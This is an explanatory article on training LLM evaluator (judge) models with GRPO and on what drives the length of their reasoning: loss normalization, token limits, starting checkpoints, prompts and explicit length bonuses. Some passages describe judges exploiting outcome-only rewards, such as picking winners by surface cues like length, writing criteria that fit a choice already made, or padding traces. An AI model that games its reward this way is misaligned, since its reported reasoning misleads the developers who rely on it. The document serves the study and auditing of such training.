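# Rewarding longer reasoning in evaluator models and the verbosity it produces

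## Models that judge other models, and how they are trained to reason first

An evaluator model, or judge, is a language model that scores another model's output or picks the better of two outputs. Developers use judges because much of what they want from a chatbot (a clear explanation, a workable plan, a sensible refusal) can't be checked against a list of correct answers, and paying people to read everything is slow and expensive. Many developers now use reinforcement learning to train their judges to write out reasoning before they decide. That reasoning can run to hundreds of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) or more, and each token takes time and money to generate. Anyone who trains or audits such a judge needs to know whether longer reasoning makes its decisions more accurate or only makes them look more careful.

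### What a judge does

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, made the first systematic study of using language models as judges. They had GPT-4 compare chatbot answers and found that it agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. In one example, a user asks how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life, with three examples. One chatbot gives three near-identical lines about the money supply, while the other explains the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4 wrote that the first answer was repetitive and lacked clear examples, and that the second was more helpful.

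In a pairwise comparison, an evaluator model chooses the better of two responses. Its choice is the *verdict*, and the text a model writes before its verdict or final answer is the *reasoning trace*.

A judge can also grade a single answer. In *J1*, a Meta project on judges that reason, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one version to give scores from 0 to 10. Given an answer that claims Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum entanglement, such a judge might write that the thought experiment is about superposition and then give the answer a 3.

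In pairwise comparison, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, as Zheng and colleagues point out. Pairwise judges also have position bias, so the verdict may flip when the two answers switch order. Single scores can miss small differences and tend to shift when the judge changes.

Judge models replace human graders in some benchmarks. *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test built from Brazilian examinations for judicial posts, used four frontier models to grade the written answers of 23 models, including some of the judges themselves. Each judge cost roughly $4 to $6 per model graded, and the four ranked the models almost identically. Judges are also used to filter data. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), Chen, Zhao and colleagues had a large model evaluate about 109,000 pairs of answers and discarded every pair where its verdict disagreed with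 the existing label. A judge can also pick the best of several candidate answers before a user sees any of them.

Judges have the most influence when they are used in training, because their errors then affect the next model's behavior rather than a benchmark ranking. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the *policy*, produces outputs. Each output gets a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward outputs more likely. For a mathematics problem, a simple program can compute the reward by checking the final answer. It can't do this for a research report, so a judge supplies the reward. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, describes using automatic checkers for logic and code, a pairwise judge for open-ended tasks, and a second judge that marks research reports against a list of criteria.

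### A bare number, or reasoning first

The older kind of reward model writes nothing. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the usual recipe. Developers copy a language model, replace the layer that produces text with one that produces a single number, and train the result on triples: a prompt, an answer that people chose, and an answer that they rejected. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two answers, the model's implied probability that people prefer the first is

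e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂),

which is the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard way to turn scores into odds. Training pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's.

These models take little compute to run, but they give no reasons for their scores, which can be a problem. In an example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a number-only model scored three one-sentence answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer scored 4.48, and a copy made wrong by changing "superposition" to "entanglement" scored 4.47. The same wrong answer with an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics scored 4.66. Under the formula above, the gap between 4.66 and 4.48 is a 54% preference for the wrong answer over the right one. An auditor can't tell from the scores alone whether the model missed the physics error or favored the longer sentence.

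A generative judge keeps the text-producing layer, so it can write an assessment and end with a verdict in a fixed format that a program can read. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that the written assessment makes the decision easier to inspect. Because they considered the reasoning of earlier generative judges too superficial to be of much use, they trained the reasoning itself.

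### Turning preferences into a task with a right answer

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the result. A program can't check the quality of a poem or a piece of advice, but it can check a judge's verdict on which of two answers is better by comparing it with a label. Each training example has a prompt x, two answers a and b, and a label that records which answer is better. The judge, which is the policy being trained, reads x, a and b, writes a reasoning trace and gives a verdict. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise.

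The labels can come from human votes or from building pairs in which one answer is known to be worse. Whitehouse and colleagues used no human labels. For 17,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, they had a model write a distorted version of the user's instruction and answer that instead, then used the result as the worse answer. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer was a solution that ended in the wrong result. They trained on both orders of each pair to counter position bias, and in one variant gave the reward only when the judge was right in both orders. The same pairs can train a judge that scores each answer without seeing the other, with a reward if the better answer gets the higher score.

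In *RM-R1*, Chen and colleagues trained the judge by imitation before reinforcement learning. They prompted stronger models to write reasoning that justified the known label, then trained the judge to reproduce it, so that the judge already reasoned at length when reinforcement learning began.

This conversion makes the reward depend only on the verdict. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) call this an outcome-level reward in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. A lucky guess is rare in a mathematics problem with an open answer, but in a choice between two answers a random guess earns the reward half the time, or a quarter of the time if the judge must be right with the answers in both orders. A trace can therefore be careless, irrelevant or padded and still receive full reward. Chen and colleagues warn in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* that a judge can learn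 to pick the winner from surface cues such as length and then write criteria that fit the choice.

### One step of GRPO

Most of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics. GRPO grades each output by comparing it with other outputs for the same prompt.

First, sample a group of outputs from the current policy. Here the policy is a judge, the prompt contains one pair of answers, and the label says that answer B is better. Suppose the group has four outputs. Next, give each output its reward r. Then compute the *advantage* A of each output i, which measures how much better it did than its group:

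Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

| Output | Length of trace | Verdict | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 tokens | B | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| 2 | 650 tokens | B | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| 3 | 420 tokens | A | 0 | −0.75 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 300 tokens | B | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Finally, the algorithm adjusts the policy to make every token in outputs 1, 2 and 4 more probable in its context and every token in output 3 less probable.

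Let ρ be the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The token contributes the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ)A to the quantity that training maximizes, where A is the token's advantage and clip(ρ) limits ρ to a narrow range around 1. Clipping removes any gain from changing a token's probability by a large amount in a single update. A separate penalty, the KL term, grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself. The original formula averages over the tokens in each output, then over the outputs in the group.

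Every token in an output gets the same advantage. If output 2 reached its verdict in the first 150 tokens and spent the next 500 restating it, the restatement would get the same +0.58 as the reasoning that produced the verdict, because GRPO does not score parts of an output separately. The size of the advantage also depends on the other outputs in the group. The one wrong verdict in the table gets −1.73, but if two verdicts were right and two wrong, each right one would get +1 and each wrong one −1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias toward prompts where nearly all outputs are right or nearly all are wrong. When all four verdicts agree, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. This is why Chen and colleagues, in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, kept only comparisons that their starting judge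 got right in two to six of eight attempts.

The normalization also makes some design choices matter less than they seem to. *RM-R1* gives a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, where *J1* mainly uses 1 and 0. Recalculating the table with −1 in place of 0 gives exactly the same advantages. Yet *J1* reports different benchmark scores after adding a negative reward for wrong verdicts, by as much as six points on a set of 205 pairs. The most likely cause is ordinary variation between training runs, unless some outputs had no readable verdict and so received a third reward value. Other small differences between judges in this literature may also come from such variation.

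### Two different lengths

Discussions of "length" in judging often confuse the length of the judge's own reasoning with the length of the answers it judges. Either can be long while the other is short. The concise chat answers in RM-Bench average about 40 tokens each, but a judge might still write 500 tokens about two of them while it works out whether Schrödinger's cat concerns superposition or entanglement. If two worked solutions to a mathematics problem are 700 tokens each and one drops a minus sign in its second line, a judge could point to the error and give its verdict in 30 tokens.

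Length bias and padding are separate problems. A judge has a length bias if it prefers the longer of two answers more than their quality warrants. Even a reward model that outputs only a number, with no reasoning trace, can have this bias. A judge is padding if it fills its own trace with text that doesn't contribute to the verdict, and it may do so while treating long and short answers fairly. The pairwise prompt in *J1*, for example, tells the judge not to let the length of the responses influence its evaluation, but it sets no limit on how much the judge itself writes and asks it to be explicit in its thinking.

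### How researchers measure judges

Most results on judge models come from four test sets. Each consists mainly of answers with known labels, and the usual score is the share of the judge's verdicts that match those labels.

- **RewardBench**, from Lambert and colleagues, has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, across chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Strong models now score above 90%, and on the 2025 successor by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, scores run about 20 points lower.
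- **RM-Bench**, from Liu and colleagues, pairs right answers with subtly wrong ones and writes each in a short, a detailed and a formatted version, so that style and correctness can pull in opposite directions.
- **JudgeBench**, from Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, has 350 difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, with one objectively correct answer in each.
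- **PPE**, or Preference Proxy Evaluations, from Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, combines 16,038 human votes between chatbot answers with a set of answers whose correctness a program can check.

Frick and colleagues also trained language models on scores from different reward models and had the public compare the resulting language models. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse language models. A judge's score on labeled pairs is evidence of how well it judges those pairs, but it is a weaker guide to how well the judge will work as a source of reward.

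### Why longer reasoning looked promising

The case for longer judge reasoning began as an analogy with mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards had taught models to write long reasoning traces before they answered, and models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had become much better at both subjects by doing so. Chen and colleagues cite those gains as their inspiration in *RM-R1*. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the larger hope that, if a judge that reasons gives better rewards, computing power used for judging could extend the success in mathematics to tasks that no program can check.

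Tan and colleagues compared how well models judged answers with how well they solved the same problems, and the overall figures were close: 56.6% as a judge and 54.6% as a solver for GPT-4o, and 64.3% and 64.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If judging an answer draws on much the same ability as producing one, whatever improves solving should also improve judging. The match was looser within subjects, though. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the coding problems but judged only 64% of the coding pairs correctly. Early results also suggested that more reasoning improves judging, with the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini on JudgeBench rising from about 71% to 81% between its low and high reasoning settings.

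By March 2026, research on generative judges had turned toward ever longer rationales, according to *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026). Models that output only a number had also improved. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists the eight-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, one such model, at 93.7% on RewardBench and 82.6% on RM-Bench. The 70-billion-parameter *J1* judge, which always writes out its reasoning, had scored 93.3% and 82.7%. The two models differ in training data and size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, but it shows that a judge can reach this level on both tests without writing out any reasoning.

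## How training changes the length of a judge's reasoning when no reward mentions length

A judge's reasoning can grow or shrink during reinforcement learning even when the reward depends only on the verdict. An *explicit length incentive* is a term in the reward that depends on the number of tokens written. An *implicit length incentive* is a pressure on length from another part of the setup, which can be the formula that averages the loss, the limit on output tokens, the model that training starts from, or the prompt. None of these implicit sources appear in the reward function, so an auditor has to check each one separately.

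### Dividing the loss by length

Leaving out the KL term, the original GRPO formula for a group of G outputs is

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ)Aᵢ),

where |oᵢ| is the length of output i and t runs over its tokens. At the first update every ρ equals 1, so each token of output i carries a weight of Aᵢ/|oᵢ|, apart from the shared factor 1/G.

Suppose two traces end in the wrong verdict, each with an advantage of −1. Each token gets a weight of −0.01 in a trace of 100 tokens and −0.001 in a trace of 1,000. The update penalizes each token of the short trace ten times as much, so training discourages long errors less than short ones. When both verdicts are right, each with an advantage of +1, the weights are +0.01 and +0.001 per token, so training favors the short trace.

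The number of wrong verdicts can't by itself make a judge write more or less under GRPO. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues otherwise, saying that a hard training set produces more wrong outputs, which creates a bias toward length until the model can solve most of the questions. But GRPO measures each reward against the group's average, so the advantages in a group always sum to zero. If one verdict in eight is right, it gets +2.65 and the seven wrong ones get −0.38 each, or −2.65 in total. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same point in general terms and concludes that the length bias does not have a very significant effect in GRPO.

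The same work finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes one probability ratio for a whole output instead of one per token. GSPO clips whole outputs, which removes many more tokens from the update. Correct outputs then dominate the update, and responses keep getting shorter. Dividing by length can therefore have little effect on average length under GRPO but shorten outputs under GSPO. For GRPO, the formula predicts that wrong traces will get longer relative to correct ones.

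### The Dr. GRPO correction

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified this bias and proposed a correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"). Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of output tokens, instead of |oᵢ|, and it no longer divides the advantage by the group's standard deviation. With a constant of 1,000, every token in a wrong trace with an advantage of −1 gets −0.001, whether the trace has 100 tokens or 1,000.

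Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Output length rose along with the reward under both methods, but it kept rising under GRPO alone after the reward had begun to level off. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and accuracy was similar. Some of the growth in length therefore came with real improvement, and the rest seems to have come from GRPO's formula. Dr. GRPO changes one other thing besides the length term, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the length term alone.

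Switching algorithms doesn't necessarily remove the bias. The formula for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO adapts, doesn't divide by length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they checked did. They suspect the practice comes from pretraining, where every text sequence has the same length and the division does no harm.

### How much the division explains

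Later experiments mostly confirm that wrong outputs grow longer, but their results differ on how much this matters. *RL in Name Only* (2025) tested a simpler training method on right outputs alone and on both right and wrong outputs. Adding the wrong ones produced longer text. The paper warns that researchers often read this growth as a sign that a model is learning to reason.

The measured growth can be small, though. *R²PO* (2026) compared an early GRPO checkpoint (100 steps) with a later one on 100 grade-school math problems. Right answers stayed at 212 tokens, while wrong answers grew from 281 to 295. The wrong answers were already a third longer at the early checkpoint, probably in part because hard problems lead to both longer text and more mistakes. A length gap at one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence of the bias, and a gap that widens on the same problems is better evidence.

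*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) tested whether the length bias could explain differences in accuracy. The bias should favor short answers when a model trains only on right outputs and long answers when it trains only on wrong ones, so length might have explained why the two setups performed differently. The performance pattern was the same when Dr. GRPO's correction was used to remove the bias. Removing the bias saves tokens, but there is little evidence here that it makes a model much more accurate.

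Researchers also disagree about what should replace the division. One popular alternative divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so that every token counts equally. *Learning When to Think* (2026) uses it for a model that switches between brief and long reasoning, because the original formula would have given weaker updates to the long mode, which handles the hardest problems. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this alternative is also biased. In a group with two right verdicts of 300 tokens each and two wrong verdicts of 900 tokens each, the original GRPO formula gives the right and wrong sides equal total weight. When every token counts equally, the wrong side gets three times the weight of the right side, because it has 1,800 of the 2,400 tokens. Dr. GRPO's constant divisor gives the same ratio.

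They compared both rules on two models and two sets of mathematics problems. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, counting every token equally reached a higher peak accuracy on both training sets. With Qwen3-1.7B, the original formula finished ahead on both (44.8% against 43.6%, and 46.1% against 43.5%). Their own rule averages over tokens separately for right and wrong outputs, then weights each average by the number of outputs in its group. By the end of training, it usually matched the other rules or beat them by a small margin. *VL Norm* (2025) reports that the variance of an output's gradient (the noise in its contribution to the update) grows in proportion to the output's length, which is a reason not to drop length from the formula entirely.

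These experiments used models that solve problems, not judges. The arithmetic applies to any policy, but the effect could be larger or smaller for a judge, because a judge choosing between two answers is often right by luck.

An auditor should start with the training code. The library version and its averaging setting are better evidence than the formula printed in a paper, which may not match the code that ran, as the PPO implementations show. The judges J1, RM-R1 and Think-RM all used a training library called verl. Its PPO code divided each output's loss by its length when Liu and colleagues checked it in March 2025, but by May 2026 Huang and colleagues described equal weight per token as the default. In *RM-R1*, Chen and colleagues print the original GRPO formula, which divides by length, while the Think-RM paper prints one with a single ratio per output and no average over tokens.

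### The token limit

Every training run has a maximum output length. A judge that reaches it before giving a verdict usually gets the same reward as one that gives the wrong verdict, because the program that assigns the reward finds no correct verdict.

A tight limit on trace length works as a length penalty even though the reward has no length term. An unfinished trace gets a reward of 0, so stopping early can be worthwhile. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time with a short trace and 80% of the time with a long one that finishes. With a reward of 1 or 0, the long trace has the higher expected reward only if it hits the limit less than 12.5% of the time, since 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7. Even a random guess between two answers has an expected reward of 0.5, which is better than not finishing.

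GRPO's division by length weakens the penalty for unfinished traces. An unfinished trace of 4,096 tokens with an advantage of −1 gets only −0.00024 per token, about a fortieth of what each token gets in a 100-token error with the same advantage. Dr. GRPO would weight the tokens of both traces equally. Some training code may also exclude unfinished outputs from the loss, so the judge gets no training signal from them. An auditor needs to know which of these applies before estimating how strongly the token limit pushes the judge toward shorter reasoning.

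The effect of a token limit depends more on how often traces reach it than on its size. Whitehouse and colleagues set a maximum of 4,096 tokens, but their judges averaged around 500 tokens or less, so the limit probably had little effect. Chen and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens in their main *RM-R1* runs. In a separate experiment, they started from a model that had already learned to write long reasoning and trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter judge with limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens. All the copies had the same reward, but the 512-token limit must have strongly favored shorter traces.

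Think-RM shows why this matters when interpreting results. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Think-RM*, trained an eight-billion-parameter judge in two stages. First it imitated long traces from a stronger reasoning model, and then it went through GRPO with a reward based only on the verdict. They tested it after each stage:

| Test set | Tokens after imitation | Tokens after GRPO | Change in length | Accuracy after imitation | Accuracy after GRPO |
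|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 3,229 | 1,799 | −44% | 75.2% | 75.1% |
| RewardBench | 2,267 | 1,423 | −37% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 1,588 | 1,125 | −29% | 71.5% | 73.3% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (validation) | 1,336 | 1,019 | −24% | 74.9% | 81.5% |

On RM-Bench, the judge used over 1,400 fewer tokens per comparison with almost no loss of accuracy, which means much of its earlier reasoning there was unnecessary for the verdict. Hong and colleagues attribute the reduction to the judge dropping redundant steps it had picked up from the stronger model.

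The token limit may also explain the shorter reasoning. The imitation stage and the tests both allowed up to 16,384 tokens, but GRPO capped responses at 4,096. A judge that averages 3,229 tokens on some prompts will probably exceed 4,096 on a fair share of them, and it loses the reward each time it does so in training. The largest reductions came on the test sets with the longest traces, as we would expect if the limit caused them, though longer traces may also have contained more to cut. Both explanations could be true. Repeating the GRPO stage with a limit of 16,384 tokens would help to separate them, as would counting how many training outputs reached 4,096.

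### The starting point

Reinforcement learning adjusts what a model already does, so a judge's length at the end of training depends heavily on its length at the beginning. The clearest evidence comes from *J1* and Think-RM, which both trained a judge from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. Before any extra training, this model wrote about 350 tokens when judging pairs in Think-RM's tests. In *J1*, Whitehouse and colleagues applied GRPO to it directly, and most of their pairwise judges settled at around 500 tokens. For Think-RM, Hong and colleagues first trained it to imitate long traces, and after GRPO it still wrote between 1,019 and 1,799 tokens.

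For each pair of answers, Hong and colleagues sampled ten traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B and trained their judge to imitate the longest one that reached the right verdict. When they used the shortest correct trace instead, the judge wrote less and was less accurate, even after reinforcement learning. An auditor who looked only at the reward used in reinforcement learning would therefore miss this influence on length.

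The comparison between *J1* and Think-RM isn't a controlled experiment, since the two projects also used different data, prompts and weights for the KL term (0.01 for the eight-billion-parameter *J1* judge and 0.0001 for Think-RM). The KL term can also act as an implicit length incentive, because a large penalty discourages the judge from moving away from the trace length of the reference copy of the policy, whether that is short or long.

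*RM-R1* starts with two kinds of Qwen model. Chen and colleagues trained ordinary instruction-tuned models on about 8,700 written judgments before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first version of each judgment, and OpenAI's o3 rewrote the roughly 25% that reached the wrong verdict. The other models, which had already learned from 800,000 examples produced with DeepSeek-R1, went straight to reinforcement learning.

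They also tracked length while training a 14-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model with and without the imitation stage. Without imitation, the traces grew steadily, but the reward dropped sharply near the end, which they suggest may have been due to overfitting. With it, the traces began longer, became more concise and then grew again, while the reward rose smoothly. The run without imitation also had an extra reward for correct format, so imitation was not the only difference between the runs. Still, the results show that growing length is a poor sign of progress on its own, since the traces grew steadily in the run that became unstable.

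### The prompt, the format reward and the entropy bonus

A prompt can set a minimum length for the reasoning by asking for particular contents. The pairwise prompt in *J1* asks for evaluation criteria, a detailed comparison of the two answers and, where helpful, a reference answer. The pointwise judge sees one answer at a time and has nothing to compare it with, and its traces settled at 300 to 400 tokens, compared with around 500 for the pairwise judge. Comparing two answers still takes more tokens with the pointwise judge, because it has to write a trace for each, or 600 to 800 tokens in total.

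*RM-R1* gives instruction-tuned models a prompt that requires more steps than the one for models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. For a chat question, the instruction-tuned judge must write a weighted list of criteria, justify the criteria and then evaluate both answers with quotations or summaries. For a reasoning question, it must solve the problem itself before comparing the answers. The other prompt mainly specifies how to write the verdict. Any difference in length between the two kinds of judge could therefore come from the prompt as well as from the starting model.

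A format reward encourages the judge to put its reasoning and verdict inside the required tags. The reward is the same for 50 tokens of reasoning as for 5,000, so it doesn't directly favor any length, but it can strengthen the effect of the token limit. In the *RM-R1* run without imitation, a correctly formatted response scored 2 if its verdict was right and 1 if it was wrong. A response that reached the limit before its final tag would score 0, less than a correctly formatted response with a wrong verdict.

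Format rewards had little effect on accuracy. When Whitehouse and colleagues added one to the training of their eight-billion-parameter judge, its scores fell on five of six tests, by at most 1.7 points, and rose by one point on the sixth. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference, and reasoned that their models already formatted judgments properly after the imitation stage. A format reward may help more when the starting model often fails to give a readable verdict.

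Some training setups encourage exploration by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choice of next token less predictable. The bonus does not directly reward length, but when Whitehouse and colleagues tried one, the judge wrote longer and more repetitive text. Its scores fell on all six tests, including drops from 85.7% to 84.1% on RewardBench and from 42.0% to 39.4% on JudgeBench.

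### What happened to judges, and what to log

Training on verdicts alone has no fixed effect on length. In these three projects it produced steady growth, a large reduction, a reduction followed by growth, and a stable level:

| Judge | Model at the start of reinforcement learning | Limit (tokens) | Length of traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1, pairwise, 8B | Instruction-tuned | 4,096 | Settled near 500 tokens |
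| J1, pointwise, 8B | Instruction-tuned | 4,096 | Settled at 300 to 400 tokens |
| Think-RM, 8B | Trained on the longest correct traces | 4,096 | Fell from 3,229 to 1,799 tokens on RM-Bench |
| RM-R1, 14B, no imitation | Instruction-tuned | 8,192 | Rose steadily |
| RM-R1, 14B, with imitation | Trained on traces from stronger models | 8,192 | Fell, then rose |

Other judges have gone to greater extremes: the traces of JudgeLRM, another judge trained by reinforcement learning, kept growing, while reasoning collapsed in a judge trained at Netflix. The starting point accounts for much of the pattern in the table, because the judges that began with long traces were the ones that shortened them. To find out which incentive is at work in a particular run, a developer can change one part of the setup at a time and compare trace lengths on the same prompts. The following records make that possible:

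- The averaging rule in the training code, the version of the library, the token limits in training and in testing, the exact prompt, and the KL and entropy settings.
- The length of the judge's traces before reinforcement learning, on a fixed set of comparisons that the developer reuses throughout training. If there was an imitation stage, the lengths of the traces in its data and the rule for choosing them.
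- The median and the 95th percentile of trace length, as well as the mean. A few traces near the limit can raise the mean while most traces stay the same.
- The length of traces with right and wrong verdicts, separately. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tracks the normalized difference between the two, and found wrong outputs much longer than right ones when it trained a small Qwen model with GRPO. Comparing right and wrong traces about the same pair of answers removes the effect of some pairs being harder than others.
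- The share of outputs that reach the token limit and the share with no readable verdict. The second figure also includes formatting errors, which call for a different remedy.
- Accuracy on held-out comparisons, plotted next to length. Length that keeps rising after accuracy has leveled off is the pattern that Liu and colleagues found with GRPO.
- The entropy of the judge's token choices and the spread of rewards within each group. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends checking both of these together with length when entropy collapses and then explodes.
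- A sample of full traces from each stage of training, including some of the longest. The numbers can show that a judge is writing more, but someone has to read the traces to see whether the extra text is a second check of the arithmetic or the same paragraph again.

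## Adding a reward for length to a judge's training

A developer who wants a judge to reason at greater length can add a length bonus, a term in the reward function that rewards longer text. Two experiments have tested this on judges, both using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one, the judge's reasoning traces were already growing during training, and a small bonus didn't improve its verdicts. In the other, the traces had shrunk and accuracy had fallen with them, and the results of adding a bonus ranged from disastrous to good, depending on which outputs could earn it.

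### The reward in JudgeLRM

In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained judges with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each judge reads a question and two answers, writes its reasoning and gives each answer a score from 1 to 10. The answer with the higher score wins, and equal scores mean a tie. The training set had 100,000 examples labeled with GPT-4's scores. A response could be up to 2,048 tokens long.

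The reward is the sum of four parts, none of which depends on length:

| Part | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Format | All tags correct and in order | +1.0 |
| | A score outside 1 to 10 | −0.5 |
| | Severe formatting errors | −1.0 |
| Relation | Same winner as the label, or a tie where the label is a tie | +2.0 |
| | Otherwise | −1.5 |
| Absolute | Both scores equal the label's scores | +1.0 |
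| | Right winner, and the two scores are off by at most 2 points in total | +0.6 |
| | Otherwise | 0 |
| Confidence | Right winner, and a gap between the scores at least as wide as the label's | +0.2 |
| | Otherwise | 0 |

A perfect output earns 4.2. In one example, a user asks how to get an ex-boyfriend back. One answer politely suggests talking to a friend or a counselor, while the other contradicts itself and drifts into advertising. GPT-4 scored them 8 and 4. The smaller judge gave 7 and 3, which earns 3.8: 1.0 for the format, 2.0 for the right winner, 0.6 for differing from GPT-4's scores by two points in total, and 0.2 for matching GPT-4's four-point gap. Scores of 6 and 3 would earn 3.0.

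Both judges' traces grew longer during training anyway. To test whether longer responses improve performance, Chen and colleagues added a fifth term to the larger judge's reward. This term is +0.2 if the reasoning exceeds 120 tokens, −1.0 if the output reaches the token limit, and 0 otherwise.

They tested the trained judge on PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 comparisons that people had labeled as a win, a tie or a loss for the first answer. Agreement is the share of verdicts that match the labels. Precision, recall and F1 are calculated for each label. For "tie", for example, precision is the share of the judge's "tie" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of the true ties that the judge finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

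| Reward used in training | Agreement | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four parts | 78.28 | 74.90 | 75.74 | 75.05 |
| All four parts plus the length term | 78.28 | 75.81 | 69.19 | 71.34 |
| Format and relation only | 75.78 | 69.09 | 73.69 | 70.36 |

Chen and colleagues conclude from the lower F1 that encouraging verbosity does not benefit judging. But agreement is identical in the first two rows, so the judge with the length term got just as many verdicts right, though probably different ones. The F1 figures aren't the harmonic means of the precision and recall next to them, which suggests that each figure is an average over the three labels. Ties make up only about 10% of the test set, yet they would count for a third of such an average. If the judge missed 25 more of the roughly 100 ties and got 25 more of the other 900 comparisons right, agreement would stay the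 same and average recall would fall by about 6.5 points, almost exactly the drop in the table.

If that reading is right, the length term made the judge worse at recognizing ties and slightly better at picking winners. Chen and colleagues also report scores that exclude ties, but not for the judge trained with the length term, and that missing score would settle the question. For a judge that must always pick a winner, the fall in F1 is not evidence that the length term was harmful.

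The experiment is also not a strong test of longer reasoning. The threshold of 120 tokens is about 90 words, while one of the larger judge's traces, about two sets of study notes on American history, is more than 300 words long. If nearly every trace passes the threshold, nearly every output gets the same +0.2, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's average. The length term would then affect training only through the −1.0 at the token limit, which is a length penalty. The published trace lengths are for judges trained without the length term, so the judge trained with it may have written more, less or the same. The experiment also covers only one model, one threshold and one set of scores, so ordinary variation between training runs could account for part of the difference.

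### Why a bonus of 0.2 can matter

Under GRPO, the effect of a length bonus depends on how much the other rewards in the group vary. A bonus of 0.2 could therefore still cause harm, even though it is less than 5% of a perfect score in JudgeLRM.

Take eight outputs for the same pair of answers, all of them perfect. Each earns 4.2, so every advantage is zero. Now let one trace run past 120 tokens, so that it earns 4.4. The group's mean becomes 4.225 and its standard deviation becomes 0.066. The table compares this group with one in which four verdicts are wrong:

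| Group | Output | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight perfect verdicts | One trace over 120 tokens | 4.4 | +2.65 |
| | Seven shorter traces | 4.2 | −0.38 |
| Four perfect, four wrong | One perfect, over 120 tokens | 4.4 | +1.06 |
| | Three perfect, shorter | 4.2 | +0.98 |
| | Four wrong, shorter | −0.5 | −1.00 |

In the group of perfect verdicts, the long trace gets the same advantage that a single right verdict would get among seven wrong ones. With a bonus of b, the long trace is 7b/8 above the mean and the standard deviation is √7 × b/8, so b cancels and the advantage is √7, or 2.65, whether the bonus is 0.002 or 0.2. Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this matters only if the bonus is tiny too. In the mixed group, the bonus puts the long perfect trace's advantage only 0.08 above that of the short perfect ones.

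The bonus therefore has the strongest effect on comparisons that the judge already gets right every time, where extra reasoning can help least. It also affects comparisons that the judge always gets wrong, because JudgeLRM's length term doesn't depend on the verdict. If all eight traces were equally wrong and only one was long, the long one would also get +2.65.

JudgeLRM's graded scores give it some protection. Eight traces can agree on the winner and still earn different rewards, because some match GPT-4's scores exactly and others are a point or two off. When a judge's reward is only 1 or 0, all traces in a group with identical verdicts earn the same reward unless a length term separates them. Such groups become more common as the judge improves, so the length term gains influence late in training even if its weight stays the same.

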